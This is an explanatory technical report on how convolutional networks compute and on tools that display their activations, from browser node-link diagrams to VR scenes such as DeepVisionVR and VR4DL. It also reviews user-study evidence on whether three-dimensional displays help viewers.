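# Visualising the Inside of Convolutional Networks: Activation Maps, Unit Browsers and Three-Dimensional Interfaces

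## What a convolutional network computes and what there is to show

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each category it can recognise. It works in layers, each an array of numbers that the program calculates from the previous layer using other numbers called weights. A training procedure runs through a large collection of labelled images and makes small changes to the weights until the scores are right most of the time. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for, and nobody labels the numbers in the middle layers.

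Researchers and teachers have built many tools for looking at those numbers. Some show a layer as a grid of small grey pictures. Others catalogue the parts of the network, with sample images that make each part respond. Still others draw the network as points and lines, either flat on a screen or as a scene that a viewer can walk through in a headset. Judging these displays takes some knowledge of what the network calculates and how much there is to show.

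Convolutional networks remain common in computer vision, although they now share the field with vision transformers, a newer design in which every patch of the image can exchange information with every other patch. Transformers gained an advantage over convolutional networks, but later convolutional designs recovered much of it, according to the survey of the field in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026). Ultralytics, a company that develops YOLO models and so has an interest in promoting them, claims in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that the YOLO family of object detectors, which relies on standard convolutions, is still the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. HealthDay's *ESC* (2026) describes a study of 29,921 women in which a convolutional network detected signs of high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke in routine mammograms. Most large benchmarks of methods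 for explaining networks also still use convolutional designs such as ResNet and VGG, according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026).

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of 1,024 brightness values. A colour picture has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue.

The basic operation is convolution, and it needs a filter, which is a small block of weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 25 weights by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. That gives a single number for that patch. Then the filter moves along by a step and the same thing happens again, until it has covered the whole image. For a filter w with bias b, the result at row i and column j is

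z(i, j) = b + Σ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n),

where x is the image and the sum runs over the rows m and columns n of the filter.

A weighted sum can detect a pattern such as an edge. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, with no bias. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch with a dark left column (0) and a bright right column (1), each row adds 1 and the sum is 3. Swapping those two columns gives −3. The sum therefore measures how strongly a patch resembles an edge that goes from dark on the left to bright on the right. In real networks, training finds the weights, and the first layer often contains filters much like this one.

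The network then applies a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the sum, replacing every negative number with zero and leaving the rest unchanged: a = max(0, z). In the example, the value for the dark-to-bright edge stays at 3 and the value for the opposite edge becomes 0. Without some rule of this kind, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

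Each filter produces a grid of numbers. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the lecture notes for Stanford's visual recognition course CS231n, gives the length of each side of the grid as (W − F + 2P)/S + 1, where W is the width of the input, F the width of the filter, P the number of zeros added as padding at each border, and S the stride, or step size. A 5 by 5 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 32 by 32 image without padding fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so its output is a 28 by 28 grid, which can be drawn as a picture.

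A layer has several filters and so produces several grids, which pooling then shrinks. In the usual version, 2 by 2 max pooling, the network cuts each grid into blocks of four numbers and keeps the largest number in each, so a 28 by 28 grid becomes 14 by 14. Pooling has no weights to learn, and it loses some information about exactly where a pattern occurred.

The next convolutional layer does to these shrunken grids what the previous one did to the image, except that its filters normally extend through all the grids at once, which matters for drawing. If there are six grids, a "5 by 5" filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 weights. Each number the layer produces also depends on a larger piece of the original image, so later layers can come to respond to larger patterns. After one 5 by 5 convolution, one pooling and another 5 by 5 convolution, the piece measures 14 by 14 pixels. CS231n mentions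 edges and blotches of colour for the first layer, and honeycombs and wheels for higher layers.

The last few layers of many networks are fully connected, which means that every number in the layer is a weighted sum of every number in the layer before, with a separate weight for each pair. The final layer has one number per category, and this is the class score, or logit. Class scores can have any size and sign. To read them as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

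p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k),

where s_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Anyone who wants to explain why a network chose one class over another will run into this fact again.

### Neurons, channels and units

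Writers on neural networks use these terms loosely, so a count means little unless the terms are defined. *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) provides a convenient example, an interactive drawing of a small network trained to read handwritten digits. The network takes a 32 by 32 image. Its first convolutional layer has six 5 by 5 filters and its second has sixteen filters, and each layer is followed by 2 by 2 max pooling. Three fully connected layers of 120, 100 and 10 neurons come next, and each of the last 10 neurons represents a digit.

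A neuron is one number that the network computes, such as the output of the fourth filter at row 10, column 12. Its value for a given image is its activation. All the neurons from the fourth filter form a channel, which here has 28 × 28 = 784 neurons that share one set of weights. The grid of their activations for one image is a feature map, also called an activation map.

A unit is whatever a network browser lists as one item. In a fully connected layer, this is a single neuron. In a convolutional layer, it is a channel, because all the neurons in a channel have identical weights and listing them separately would be pointless. Harley's network has 6 + 16 + 120 + 100 + 10 = 252 units and 6,534 neurons. "The activation of this unit" is ambiguous in a convolutional layer, because a channel of 784 neurons has 784 activations. A tool that reports one number must have taken their maximum, their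 mean or something similar.

Terminology varies between tools. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a browser-based teaching tool, describes a whole activation map as the output of one "neuron" and uses "class scores" for the values after softmax. Both usages are valid, but a "neuron" in that tool is what this report calls a channel.

### How much there is to draw

Harley's network is tiny by the standards of its field, so everything in it can be counted. The figures below were calculated by multiplication from the architecture, leaving out biases and pooling. The calculation assumes that each second-layer filter takes input from all six maps, which Harley's description does not specify.

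| Layer | Neurons | Connections | Distinct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (6 filters) | 4,704 | 117,600 | 150 |
| Second convolution (16 filters) | 1,600 | 240,000 | 2,400 |
| Fully connected, 120 | 120 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Fully connected, 100 | 100 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Output, 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 6,534 | 418,600 | 63,550 |

In the first row, each of the 4,704 neurons has 25 connections to the image, which makes 117,600 lines. But the 784 neurons in each of the six channels share the same 25 weights, so the lines represent only 150 different weights. The total also depends on the assumption about the second layer. If every filter there took input from just one map, the layer's connections would fall to 40,000 and the total to 218,600.

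The two right-hand columns show that the convolutional layers have about 85% of the connections but 4% of the distinct weights. The early layers would therefore look like the dense part of the network in a drawing with one line per connection, and would almost vanish in a drawing with one mark per weight.

Sharing weights rests on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in the others. CS231n calculates how much sharing reduces the number of learned values in the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The first layer of that network has 290,400 neurons with 363 weights each. Sharing reduces the learned values in that layer to 34,944, from the 105,705,600 it would need if every neuron had its own weights and bias.

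Networks for photographs are far larger than the digit reader. A standard one is ResNet-50, from a family that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced for sorting images into 1,000 classes. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a stride of 2, and produces 64 maps of 112 by 112, or 802,816 neurons. Each neuron has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 connections, so the layer has about 118 million, including a few at the border that lead only to padding. These connections share 9,408 distinct weights.

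A full-HD screen has about 2.07 million pixels, enough to show each neuron in this layer as one pixel but not to show its connections, which number about 57 for every pixel. For the whole of ResNet-50, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, count 11.1 million outputs from the convolutional layers and 4.1 billion multiply-and-add steps. He and colleagues had given 3.8 billion steps. Each connection takes roughly one step, so on either figure a complete line drawing of ResNet-50 would have around four billion lines. It would also need lines for the network's shortcuts, which add the input of a group of layers directly to its output.

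### Selecting, merging, summarising

No tool draws all of this. Harley observed that even for networks of practical size in 2015, a full diagram would leave the space between layers "opaque with lines". A designer therefore has to show less, by selecting a few items, merging many into one, or replacing them with a summary.

Harley draws the lines into a neuron only when the user points at it. A student project at TU Wien, documented in *The concepting and implementation process of the Vis2 CNN project*, can also merge the lines between two fully connected layers into a bundle that meets in the middle. The number of lines then grows with the sum of the two layer sizes instead of the product. Layers of 120 and 100 neurons would need 220 strands instead of 12,000 lines, but the user could no longer follow a strand from one particular neuron to another. Wang and colleagues summarise each channel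 as a square containing a heat map of its activations.

Weight sharing makes it possible to summarise a convolutional layer without losing any of its weights. The TU Wien project can switch between drawing every calculation in such a layer and drawing only its filters. For Harley's first layer, this would replace 117,600 lines, which repeat the same 150 weights at different positions, with six small grids of 25 weights. A fully connected layer with 12,000 lines has 12,000 different weights, so any shorter summary leaves out some information.

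Even small filters soon become hard to interpret as pictures. A first-layer filter can be drawn as a single grid for a greyscale image or a small colour picture for a colour image. A second-layer filter in Harley's network is a stack of six grids, one per incoming map, and what it responds to depends on what those maps contain. In ResNet-50, two of the three convolutions in each repeated block use 1 by 1 filters, each of which is a list of weights, one per incoming channel, with no spatial pattern to display.

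### Three questions about a unit

What a tool should keep depends on what the viewer wants to know. Beginners often want to know how the calculation works. Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied convolutional networks. Many of those surveyed named the computations inside the layers as the hardest part, and the instructors also pointed to the link between those computations and the overall structure. Someone who is past that stage and is looking at one unit of a trained network usually wants to know what the unit responds to, what it is connected to, or how much it mattered for a particular classification.

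To find out what a unit responds to, one measures its activation, not the class scores, across a large and varied set of images. A single feature map is not enough. If a channel is active along the stem of a handwritten 7, it may respond to vertical strokes, to thick ink, or to any edge from dark to bright, and telling these apart requires other images.

Each connection in a trained network has a weight, which stays the same for every input image and can be read without running the network. The weight gives the strength of the connection, but not how much signal passes through it for a particular image. If the sending neuron's activation is zero, even a very large weight passes nothing on. Direct connections also reach only the next layer, or a later one through a shortcut, so the weights leaving an early unit do not by themselves show how it affects the class scores.

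Measuring how much a unit mattered to one outcome for one image requires comparing the actual score with the score if the unit had behaved differently. The difference can be calculated exactly from the unit's activation and weight only near the end of the network. An example is three neurons in the last layer before the output of a digit-recognition network, where the image is a 3 that could pass for an 8.

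Neuron A has an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.1 to both classes, so it adds 0.8 to each score and doesn't change the difference between them. Neuron B has an activation of only 2, but its weights are 0.9 to "3" and −0.5 to "8". It raises the score for "3" by 1.8 and lowers the score for "8" by 1, which moves the difference by 2.8 in favour of "3". Neuron C has the largest weight of all, 3 to "3", but adds nothing because its activation is 0.

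A display of activations would show A as the brightest, and a display of weights would give C the thickest line. B contributed most to the image being classified as a 3, but it stands out in neither display. Multiplying activation by weight works here because a class score is a weighted sum of this last layer. A unit in the first convolution affects the score only through later ReLUs and pooling steps, any of which can block a change or let it through, so different ways of tracing its effect can give different answers.

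## Building a three-dimensional scene from a network

To show a network as a scene, a program must run the network on an image and store each layer's activations, along with a record of which layer feeds which. It must then give each layer a position, draw something there, and redraw the scene when the viewer moves, points at something or supplies a new image. The designer's biggest decision is whether each object in the scene represents a neuron, a feature map, a group of maps or a whole layer, because that choice determines most of what the viewer can see or do.

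### Getting the activations out

The software running a trained network normally returns only the class scores and discards the values it computed in the intermediate layers, so a visualisation tool has to request those values. Users of TensorSpace, a JavaScript library that draws networks in a web browser, first convert a trained model into a version that also outputs its intermediate layers. They then describe the architecture again, as a list of things to draw. For LeNet, a digit reader with nearly the same layers as Harley's network, the list has nine entries, from the input image to the ten outputs.

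Some designers build the scene by hand instead. Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues (2019), in *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality for Machine Learning Newcomers*, present a prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They modelled the network's shape in the editor of the Unity game engine and wrote about 1,500 lines of code to connect it to the program. That works well for one small teaching network, but a different network would need a new model.

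The program that draws the scene is usually separate from the one that runs the network. Researchers mostly run networks from Python, while Unity uses C#, so the activations have to be transferred between them. This is easy for a small network but demanding for VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford introduced in 2014. Multiplying out its layer dimensions for a 224 by 224 image gives 13.5 million convolutional activations. At four bytes each, that is 54 megabytes per image, or 1.6 gigabytes a second for video at 30 frames a second.

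Covrig ran into this problem while building a viewer that takes its input from a webcam, described in the Leiden University master's thesis *3D Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in real-time and time*. Covrig compared several ways of packing the numbers for transfer and chose MessagePack, a compact binary format. Even so, the viewer managed at most one frame a second for VGG16, against 60 for MobileNetV2, a much lighter network. A summary elsewhere in the thesis gives lower figures of 20 frames a second for small networks and 0.3 to 0.5 for big ones. Covrig blames the packing and unpacking. To work around the delay, the user can record up to 360 seconds of video, wait for the results and then play them back at up to seven frames a second.

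The other solution is to run the network inside the program that draws it. *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter, 2023), a review of 18 studies, mentions two projects that did this with Barracuda, Unity's component for running networks. Caffe2Unity, a plugin for exploring the 2012 ImageNet winner AlexNet in a headset, packages the entire deep-learning framework Caffe as a library that Unity can load. These designs avoid sending data between programs but limit the user to networks that the built-in component can run.

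### One object for every neuron

The most literal scene has a point for each neuron and a line for each connection. The Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, which its developers described in 1994, could already draw networks this way in two or three dimensions. It coloured the points and lines on a scale from negative to positive values. Harley notes that it was a tool for researchers and took some expertise to use.

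Harley applied the same approach to a convolutional network, drawing every neuron as a small coloured node and stacking the layers in order. The connecting lines posed a difficulty, so the interface shows only the lines leading into the neuron under the cursor. A neuron in the first convolutional layer has 25 of these lines, which fan out to its patch of the image, and one in the first fully connected layer has 400.

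Harley argues that this works because the connections of a convolutional network follow a regular pattern. Someone who has seen the 25 lines of one neuron can infer where its neighbour's lines go. In a convolutional layer, they can also infer the neighbour's weights, since neurons in a channel share them. In a fully connected layer, the wiring is trivial and only the 400 weights are interesting, but one neuron's weights can't be inferred from another's. To compare two such neurons, the user has to hover over one, remember what it looked like, and hover over the other.

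The lines also show only where a neuron's input came from. To find out where its output goes, the user would have to visit the neurons of the next layer one at a time.

Clicking on a neuron opens a panel with its position and role in the network, its numerical input and output, and the calculation that produced the output. For a convolutional neuron, the panel also shows the image patch and the filter as two small pictures. The panel is probably the most useful part of the design for beginners, because it connects a coloured dot in a large scene to one weighted sum they can check by hand.

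Activations and connection strengths share a colour palette that runs through many hues and gets steadily lighter from low values to high ones. Early testers lost sight of nodes whose colour matched the background, and a background in an unrelated colour was distracting. Harley settled on a large blurred patch of light as the background because no solid colour can disappear completely against it.

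Later tools used virtual reality headsets. In *VR-ANN*, Oberhauser describes a Unity program that shows neurons as spheres on a vertical plane, with a transparent box around each layer. Selecting a sphere hides every connection except its own. Incoming weights appear as numbers above the neurons they come from, and the outgoing lines also stay visible, which fills the gap in Harley's version. But the largest network shown has only 982 neurons, about a seventh of the digit reader's 6,534, and support for convolutional layers is left to future work.

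*An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts* (Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen, 2020) draws convolutional networks for specialists rather than students. Inkarbekov and colleagues describe the neurons as arranged in circles that the user flies among, and Oberhauser mentions a use in image processing for robotics. Circles give a layer a compact outline, but they suit a fully connected layer better than a convolutional one. The 784 neurons of a 28 by 28 map naturally form a grid that resembles the image. Placed one unit apart on a single ring, they would span about 250 units instead of 28, and neurons that process adjacent patches could end up far from each other.

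In all these scenes the designer decides where a neuron goes. In a force-directed graph, the weights decide. Lyu, Li and Wang, in *AIive*, a 2021 system from the University of Toronto, treat the neurons as bodies floating without gravity, where each pair attracts and repels:

attraction = k_a · W(i, j), repulsion = k_r / d(i, j)²

Here W is the weight between neurons i and j, d is the distance between them, and k_a and k_r are adjustable constants. Two neurons on their own would balance at a distance of √(k_r / (k_a · W)), so making the weight four times as large halves that distance. Neurons in the same layer have no weight between them, so the system sets W to 1 for each such pair.

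The layout thus tends to place strongly connected neurons close together. Every neuron exerts a force on all the others, and because the simulation has no friction, the graph keeps drifting. Distance no longer shows the order of the layers, so colour is used instead. The user can also drag a neuron to change its distances from the others, and the program changes the weights to match. As this happens, the pitch of a tone rises and falls with the network's accuracy.

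AIive shows a small fully connected network, though reviews sometimes incorrectly list it among viewers for convolutional networks. In the published illustration, the two hidden layers have three and four neurons. One red node represents the whole 48 by 48 pixel input, and one green node represents all seven output categories. Lyu and colleagues attribute this simplification partly to the headset's limited computing power. Because the categories share a node, a user can't tell which one a hidden neuron favours.

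### Boxes and tiles

Graphics cards draw surfaces as triangles, two for a flat square and twelve for a cube, so it is easy to estimate how much rendering work a layout creates. The figures here are calculated from VGG16's architecture and cover only its convolutional layers.

| One object stands for | Drawn as | Objects | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | Cube | 13,547,520 | 163 million |
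| A feature map | Flat tile | 4,224 | 8,448 |
| A group of maps (three groups per layer) | Flat tile | 39 | 78 |
| A layer | Box | 13 | 156 |

Drawing one tile per feature map, instead of drawing each neuron separately, cuts the number of triangles by a factor of about 19,000. The activations become the pixels of a texture, an image that the graphics card stretches over the tile. Nearly every tool for networks larger than a digit recogniser uses this method, but the tools differ in how many tiles they show at once.

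TensorSpace first shows each layer as a closed block, which opens into its feature maps when the user clicks on it. The library's examples go up to VGG16 and ResNet-50, so a large network can be loaded and opened in parts. But Covrig reports that the browser froze on InceptionV3, another large image classifier, when several layers were open at once, and that it was nearly impossible to make out which neurons were active in the last layers.

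Meissler and colleagues represent each layer as a closed box whose proportions follow the size of its output, so the viewer can see the data get narrower and deeper along the network. The boxes lie in a row on the floor of a bright virtual room. Choosing one fills the wall behind it with the layer's input, operation and output, including filters and feature maps as flat grey images. The side walls show further details, and the settings are on a patch of floor to the left. The third dimension shows the shape of the network rather than the activations. A later prototype from the same centre, described in *Neural Network Visualization in Virtual Reality* (Queck, Wohlan and Schreiber, 2022), keeps the division of the room into areas.

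*Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu, 2019) describes VR4DL, a system for biomedical researchers in which the user builds a network from boxes that represent layers. The user takes layers from a shelf, lines them up from left to right and presses a button to train the network. To delete a layer, the user throws it on the floor. After training, each box shows the activations of its layer's first filter, and a panel to the user's right shows twelve activation maps from the layer the user touched last.

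One map out of, say, 64 is a poor sample of a layer, because the order of the filters is arbitrary and the first is no more typical than the rest. The panel helps, but it has room for only twelve. VanHorn and colleagues omit the activations of fully connected layers because they have no spatial arrangement to show. This is reasonable for a tool about images, but it leaves out the end of the network, where a neuron's share of a class score is easiest to calculate.

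### All of ResNet-50 at once

ResNet-50 is harder to draw than VGG16 because it has many more feature maps, 26,560 counting the outputs of all its convolutions. It also isn't a simple chain, since its shortcuts make the data split and rejoin at every block.

Inkarbekov and colleagues repeat a claim by the developers of DeepVisionVR, a 2022 program for headsets, that earlier tools could not render ResNet-50 and mostly handled networks without splits or joins. This is a little too strong, because TensorSpace lists an interactive ResNet-50 among its demos. But a browser page with its layers closed is much easier to render than a headset scene that shows every map, which DeepVisionVR does on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

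The process starts in PyTorch, the framework that runs the network. A PyTorch network is ordinary program code and may have no fixed list of layers for a viewer to read, so the developer adds tracker modules to the code. When an image goes through the network, the trackers record the activations and the route the data took, which gives the graph of layers. This information goes to Unity, where the program lays out the graph with parallel branches side by side and joins them where the network combines them. Inkarbekov and colleagues compare the result to a system of conveyor belts.

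Each feature map becomes one texture on two triangles, so the complete set takes about 53,000 triangles, a light load for such a card. At four bytes per pixel, the 11.1 million convolutional outputs would fill about 44 megabytes of the card's eight gigabytes, so memory isn't an obstacle either. Two less obvious problems remain.

Activation maps displayed as tiles can flicker when they are far from the viewer. A map of 112 by 112 values at the far end of the scene might cover ten by ten pixels of the display. If the graphics card picked a single value for each display pixel, it would skip most of the map, and the selection would change with every small movement of the head. DeepVisionVR prevents this with mipmaps, which are series of smaller copies of a texture. Each copy is half as wide and half as high as the one before, and each of its pixels is the average of four pixels in that previous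 copy. The card uses the copy that best fits the tile's size on the display. Together, the smaller copies add only a third to the memory the texture needs, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on adds up to 1/3.

The other problem is the number of commands. If the main processor had to send the card a separate command for each of the 26,560 tiles, for every frame and each eye, sending the commands could take longer than drawing the tiles. Instanced rendering avoids this. Since the tiles all have the same shape, the program sends that shape once, with a list of positions for the copies.

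The user can walk through the finished scene, pick up an image and set it as the input, and move or resize layers to read them better. The program also displays the final classification and the distributions of weights.

### What a tile gives up

When a scene draws each feature map as a single tile, the neurons in it are not separate objects, so the viewer can't point at one, and a line drawn to the tile shows only the channel, not a position within it. The program can easily fix this by working out the row and column under the cursor. The tool in Fatemi Pour's University of Alberta thesis, *An Interactive 3D Visualization Tool to Analyze the Functionality of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), does this for VGG16. When the user hovers over a pixel of a map, the tool marks the pixels of the previous layer that went into it.

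Averaging is a more serious problem because the viewer may not notice it. Suppose one neuron in a 56 by 56 map has an activation of 1 and the rest are 0. In the first smaller copy, its pixel has a value of 0.25. After three halvings, the map is 7 by 7 and the value is 1/64, or about 0.016, which looks black. From across the room, a channel that responds strongly in one place looks the same as one that doesn't respond at all, and a channel that responds weakly everywhere looks brighter than both. Keeping the maximum of each block of four pixels instead would preserve the lone neuron but exaggerate scattered noise.

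Drawing each neuron as a cube wouldn't really solve this. A cube smaller than a pixel also fades or flickers, and drawing VGG16 this way would take 163 million triangles. Up close, though, cubes have the advantage of being visible from all sides, while a flat tile shrinks to a line when seen edge-on. A viewer walking along a row of tiles therefore sees very little unless the tiles turn towards the viewer or stand far enough apart.

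### Grouping the maps before drawing them

Even 4,224 tiles are too many to look at. Fatemi Pour reduces them to three per layer, in two stages. The tool first computes the Shannon entropy of every feature map, a measure of how evenly its values spread over the possible range:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of the map's values that fall in the k-th interval of the range. A map that is zero everywhere has an entropy of 0, and the scale runs up to 1 for a map whose values are as mixed as possible. The K-means algorithm then sorts the maps of a layer into three groups with similar entropy.

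The next stage uses principal component analysis (PCA) to make one picture for each group of maps. Each map has one value at each position in the image, and PCA finds the weighted combination of the group's maps that varies most across positions. The tool draws this combination as the group's representative, with the percentage of the variation it captures shown above. In an example with four maps from the first layer of VGG16, the representative captures 54.8% of the variation. Clicking the representative shows all the maps in the group.

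The percentage is a good feature, since few tools show how much a summary leaves out. But the grouping has a weak basis, because entropy depends on the values in a map and not on their positions. If one map is 1 in the left half of the image and 0 in the right half, and another is the reverse, their entropy is identical. The two channels will therefore always land in the same group, even though they respond to opposite sides of the image.

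Their shared representative is even worse. PCA subtracts one map from the other, which produces a picture with one bright half and one dark half. This picture captures 100% of the variation but doesn't show which channel was active on which side. Which half is bright is arbitrary, because a principal component is equally valid with its sign reversed. Viewers read brightness as activation in every other picture in the scene, so they can misread a representative even when it captures a high percentage of the variation.

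Grouping the maps by their values at each position would keep these two channels apart but take more computation. The groups would still reflect the channels' behaviour on one image, and a different image could produce different groups.

### Responding to the user

When the viewer moves, the program only has to redraw the same activations from another angle, but when the input changes, it has to run the network again.

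Harley compared the response times for camera movement and drawing input with thresholds from research on human perception. A response within 0.1 seconds feels continuous, and one within a second feels immediate. The graphics card handled camera movement, which ran at a steady 60 frames a second on a PC with a mid-range card, a Radeon HD 4850. The network ran on the main processor, an Intel Core i7-4770, which took an average of 36 milliseconds to handle input from the drawing pad. An iPad 2 also held 60 frames a second but took about 250 milliseconds to handle drawing input.

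On a tablet from 2011, the user could still move smoothly through the scene, although the network lagged a quarter of a second behind. Little can be inferred from these results about larger networks, because ResNet-50 has about 1,700 times as many convolutional outputs as the digit reader has neurons. The results also cover only speed, and Harley left it to a future trial to test whether students learn anything from the scene.

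The drawing pad originally had a "Go" button that sent the finished drawing to the network, but in user tests people didn't understand why nothing happened when they drew. The final version sends the drawing after every stroke. A user can turn a 1 into a 2 bit by bit and watch one output neuron fade while the other lights up. With the button, they would have seen only the outputs before and after the change.

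A headset leaves less time to draw each frame than a screen does. The HTC Vive, which Meissler and colleagues used, refreshes 90 times a second, so a new view for both eyes must be ready every 11 milliseconds. People can feel sick if the scene lags behind their head movements, which is the main reason to keep the network's calculation separate from the drawing. Neuromancer, a browser viewer from the forum post *Real-time 3D visualilzer for convolutional neural networks*, does this in a simple way. It runs the network in a web worker, a background process of the page, and the page collects the network's values before drawing each frame. If the network is slow, the colours update late but the camera can still move.

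The risk of sickness also affects how designers let users move around. Meissler and colleagues gave their room four walls to help users keep their bearings, and left out the ceiling so that the room wouldn't feel closed in. Oberhauser lets the user glide through the network or jump to a chosen spot. Jumping can be disorienting, but it may cause less nausea than gliding. VanHorn and colleagues avoid most of the problem by having the user stand or sit in one place, with everything in reach.

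The user's movement can also control how much the program draws. Bock and Schreiber (2018), in *Visualization of neural networks in virtual reality using Unreal Engine*, present an earlier DLR prototype. According to Fatemi Pour, it first appears as a plain cube, then shows the layers as the user comes closer, and at close range also shows the activations of the fully connected layers. This method feels natural and limits the work to what is nearby, but it makes layers at opposite ends of the network hard to compare because they are never both shown in detail.

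It is unclear how far this prototype was developed as a virtual-reality tool. The paper's abstract describes an interactive application, but Meissler and colleagues, writing at the same centre a year later, say that nobody had yet implemented and evaluated the concept in a virtual environment. According to Oberhauser, the follow-up paper, *Visualization and Exploration of Deep Learning Networks in 3D and Virtual Reality* (Schreiber and Bock, 2019), shows no connections between layers and is more about 3D graphics than headsets.

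### Which tools are still alive

The field is small. A survey that Oberhauser cites examined 311 papers from 2017 to 2021 on AI and virtual or augmented reality, and only seven used the headset to work on AI itself. Most of the tools come from a thesis or a single research project, and nobody is responsible for maintaining them afterwards. They also depend on particular versions of a game engine, a deep-learning framework and often a headset, all of which change.

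A program may therefore not work even if its code is published. VR4DL and the DLR room are both open source, but they date from 2019. TensorSpace's project page still offers seven demos, from LeNet to ResNet-50. Another viewer, *nn vis*, began as a master's project and gained headset support in December 2022. Its list of updates ends in November 2023 with the publication of the thesis.

VR-ANN is among the newest headset tools, since Oberhauser's paper cites work from 2025, but it can't yet draw a convolutional layer. A browser viewer is an easier place to start for someone who wants to look at a convolutional network today. One such viewer, Neuromancer, needs no installation and runs its network with ONNX Runtime Web, which executes models in the widely used ONNX exchange format. Its demo, though, is another small network that recognises digits.

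WebGPU, a newer programming interface, may also make browsers better suited to larger networks, because it lets a web page use the graphics card for general calculation as well as drawing. A viewer could then compute the activations on the card and colour the tiles from the same memory, without the transfer that limited Covrig's desktop program to one frame a second.

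## Whether the third dimension helps the viewer

A three-dimensional view of a network may be no easier to understand than a flat diagram. The evidence comes from a few user studies of three-dimensional network viewers and from experiments on how people read graphs and remember locations, most of which did not involve neural networks.

### What depth could add

The simplest argument for a headset is that it frees a designer from the edges of a screen, as Gu, Garcia and colleagues point out in *An XR Environment for AI Education*. XR (extended reality) here means a headset whose cameras also show the wearer's real surroundings. Their teaching system, ACHIEVE, built at Purdue University, places the layers of a small digit-reading network in an arc around a seated learner.

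Meta gives about 25 pixels per degree for the Quest 3, the headset that runs ACHIEVE, so an arc of 240 degrees is about 6,000 pixels wide. That is roughly three times the width of a full-HD laptop screen, which has 1,920 pixels across about 32 degrees of the visual field when seen from 60 centimetres, or 60 pixels per degree. However, the wearer sees less than half of the arc at a time.

Gu and colleagues also call neural networks "inherently 3D". This is partly true of convolutional layers, whose output has a height, a width and a number of channels, but fully connected layers have no spatial arrangement. Even in a convolutional layer, the order of the channels is arbitrary, so distance along that axis has no meaning. If a program draws 64 feature maps as 64 slices, the front slice hides the others, and if it spreads them out so that all are visible, the result is close to a flat grid. Showing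 the sequence of layers as well would require a fourth dimension.

A three-dimensional scene also lets the viewer see the whole network from a distance and then approach one layer. A flat diagram with zoom offers the same two views, but the viewer has to learn the zoom control, whereas turning one's head or leaning forward takes no learning. The scene's advantage here therefore comes more from comfort than from depth.

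### Following lines through a graph

The best evidence that depth helps the viewer comes from drawings with many lines. Where lines cross in a flat drawing, the viewer can start following the wrong one. If the lines lie at different depths and the viewpoint moves, near lines shift more than distant ones, which helps the viewer tell them apart. Stereo vision helps in a similar way, because each eye sees the lines from a slightly different position.

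Ware and Franck (1996), in *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions*, showed people graphs with two highlighted nodes and asked whether a path of two links connected them. They worked out how large a graph people could read with each kind of display. Stereo alone increased the size by a factor of 1.6, a picture that changed with the viewer's head position by a factor of 2.2, and the two together by a factor of 3. Another experiment compared head movement with rotation by hand and automatic rotation. The kind of motion made little difference, and all three helped more than stereo. A rotating graph on an ordinary screen should therefore provide much of the benefit without a headset.

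The effect was much larger on a sharper display. Ware and Mitchell (2008), in *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, used a very high-resolution stereo display because earlier equipment showed far less detail than the eye can resolve. With stereo and motion together, unpractised viewers made errors in fewer than 10% of trials on graphs of 333 nodes. Practised viewers stayed below 10% with up to 1,000 nodes, about ten times as many as people could manage with a flat picture.

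These factors probably overstate the advantage over a good flat diagram. Ware and Franck made their flat version by removing the depth from the three-dimensional layout, whereas a program that lays out a graph for a flat page moves the nodes to reduce crossings. A fairer comparison would give each version a layout suited to it.

The number of links matters too. When Ware and Mitchell varied nodes and links independently, the number of links minus the number of nodes best predicted the error rate. Harley's digit reader has 6,534 neurons and, by the earlier count, 418,600 connections, a difference of over 400,000. Depth cannot make all of those connections traceable. Harley draws only the lines into one neuron, which also removes most of the crossings that depth would help with. Depth should be most useful between these two extremes, in a drawing of perhaps a few hundred units that shows only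 the strongest connections.

### Remembering where things are

The experiments give little support to the idea that viewers will remember where a layer or unit is in a 3D scene. Designers often expect this because people remember where things are in a real room, and so might do the same in a virtual one.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Spatial Memory in 2D and 3D Physical and Virtual Environments*, Cockburn and McKenzie (2002) asked people to arrange small pictures of web pages and find them again later. The researchers built flat, partly three-dimensional and fully three-dimensional versions, both on a computer and as physical models. People did worse in both media as they gained more freedom to place pictures in depth, and they found the deeper versions more cluttered.

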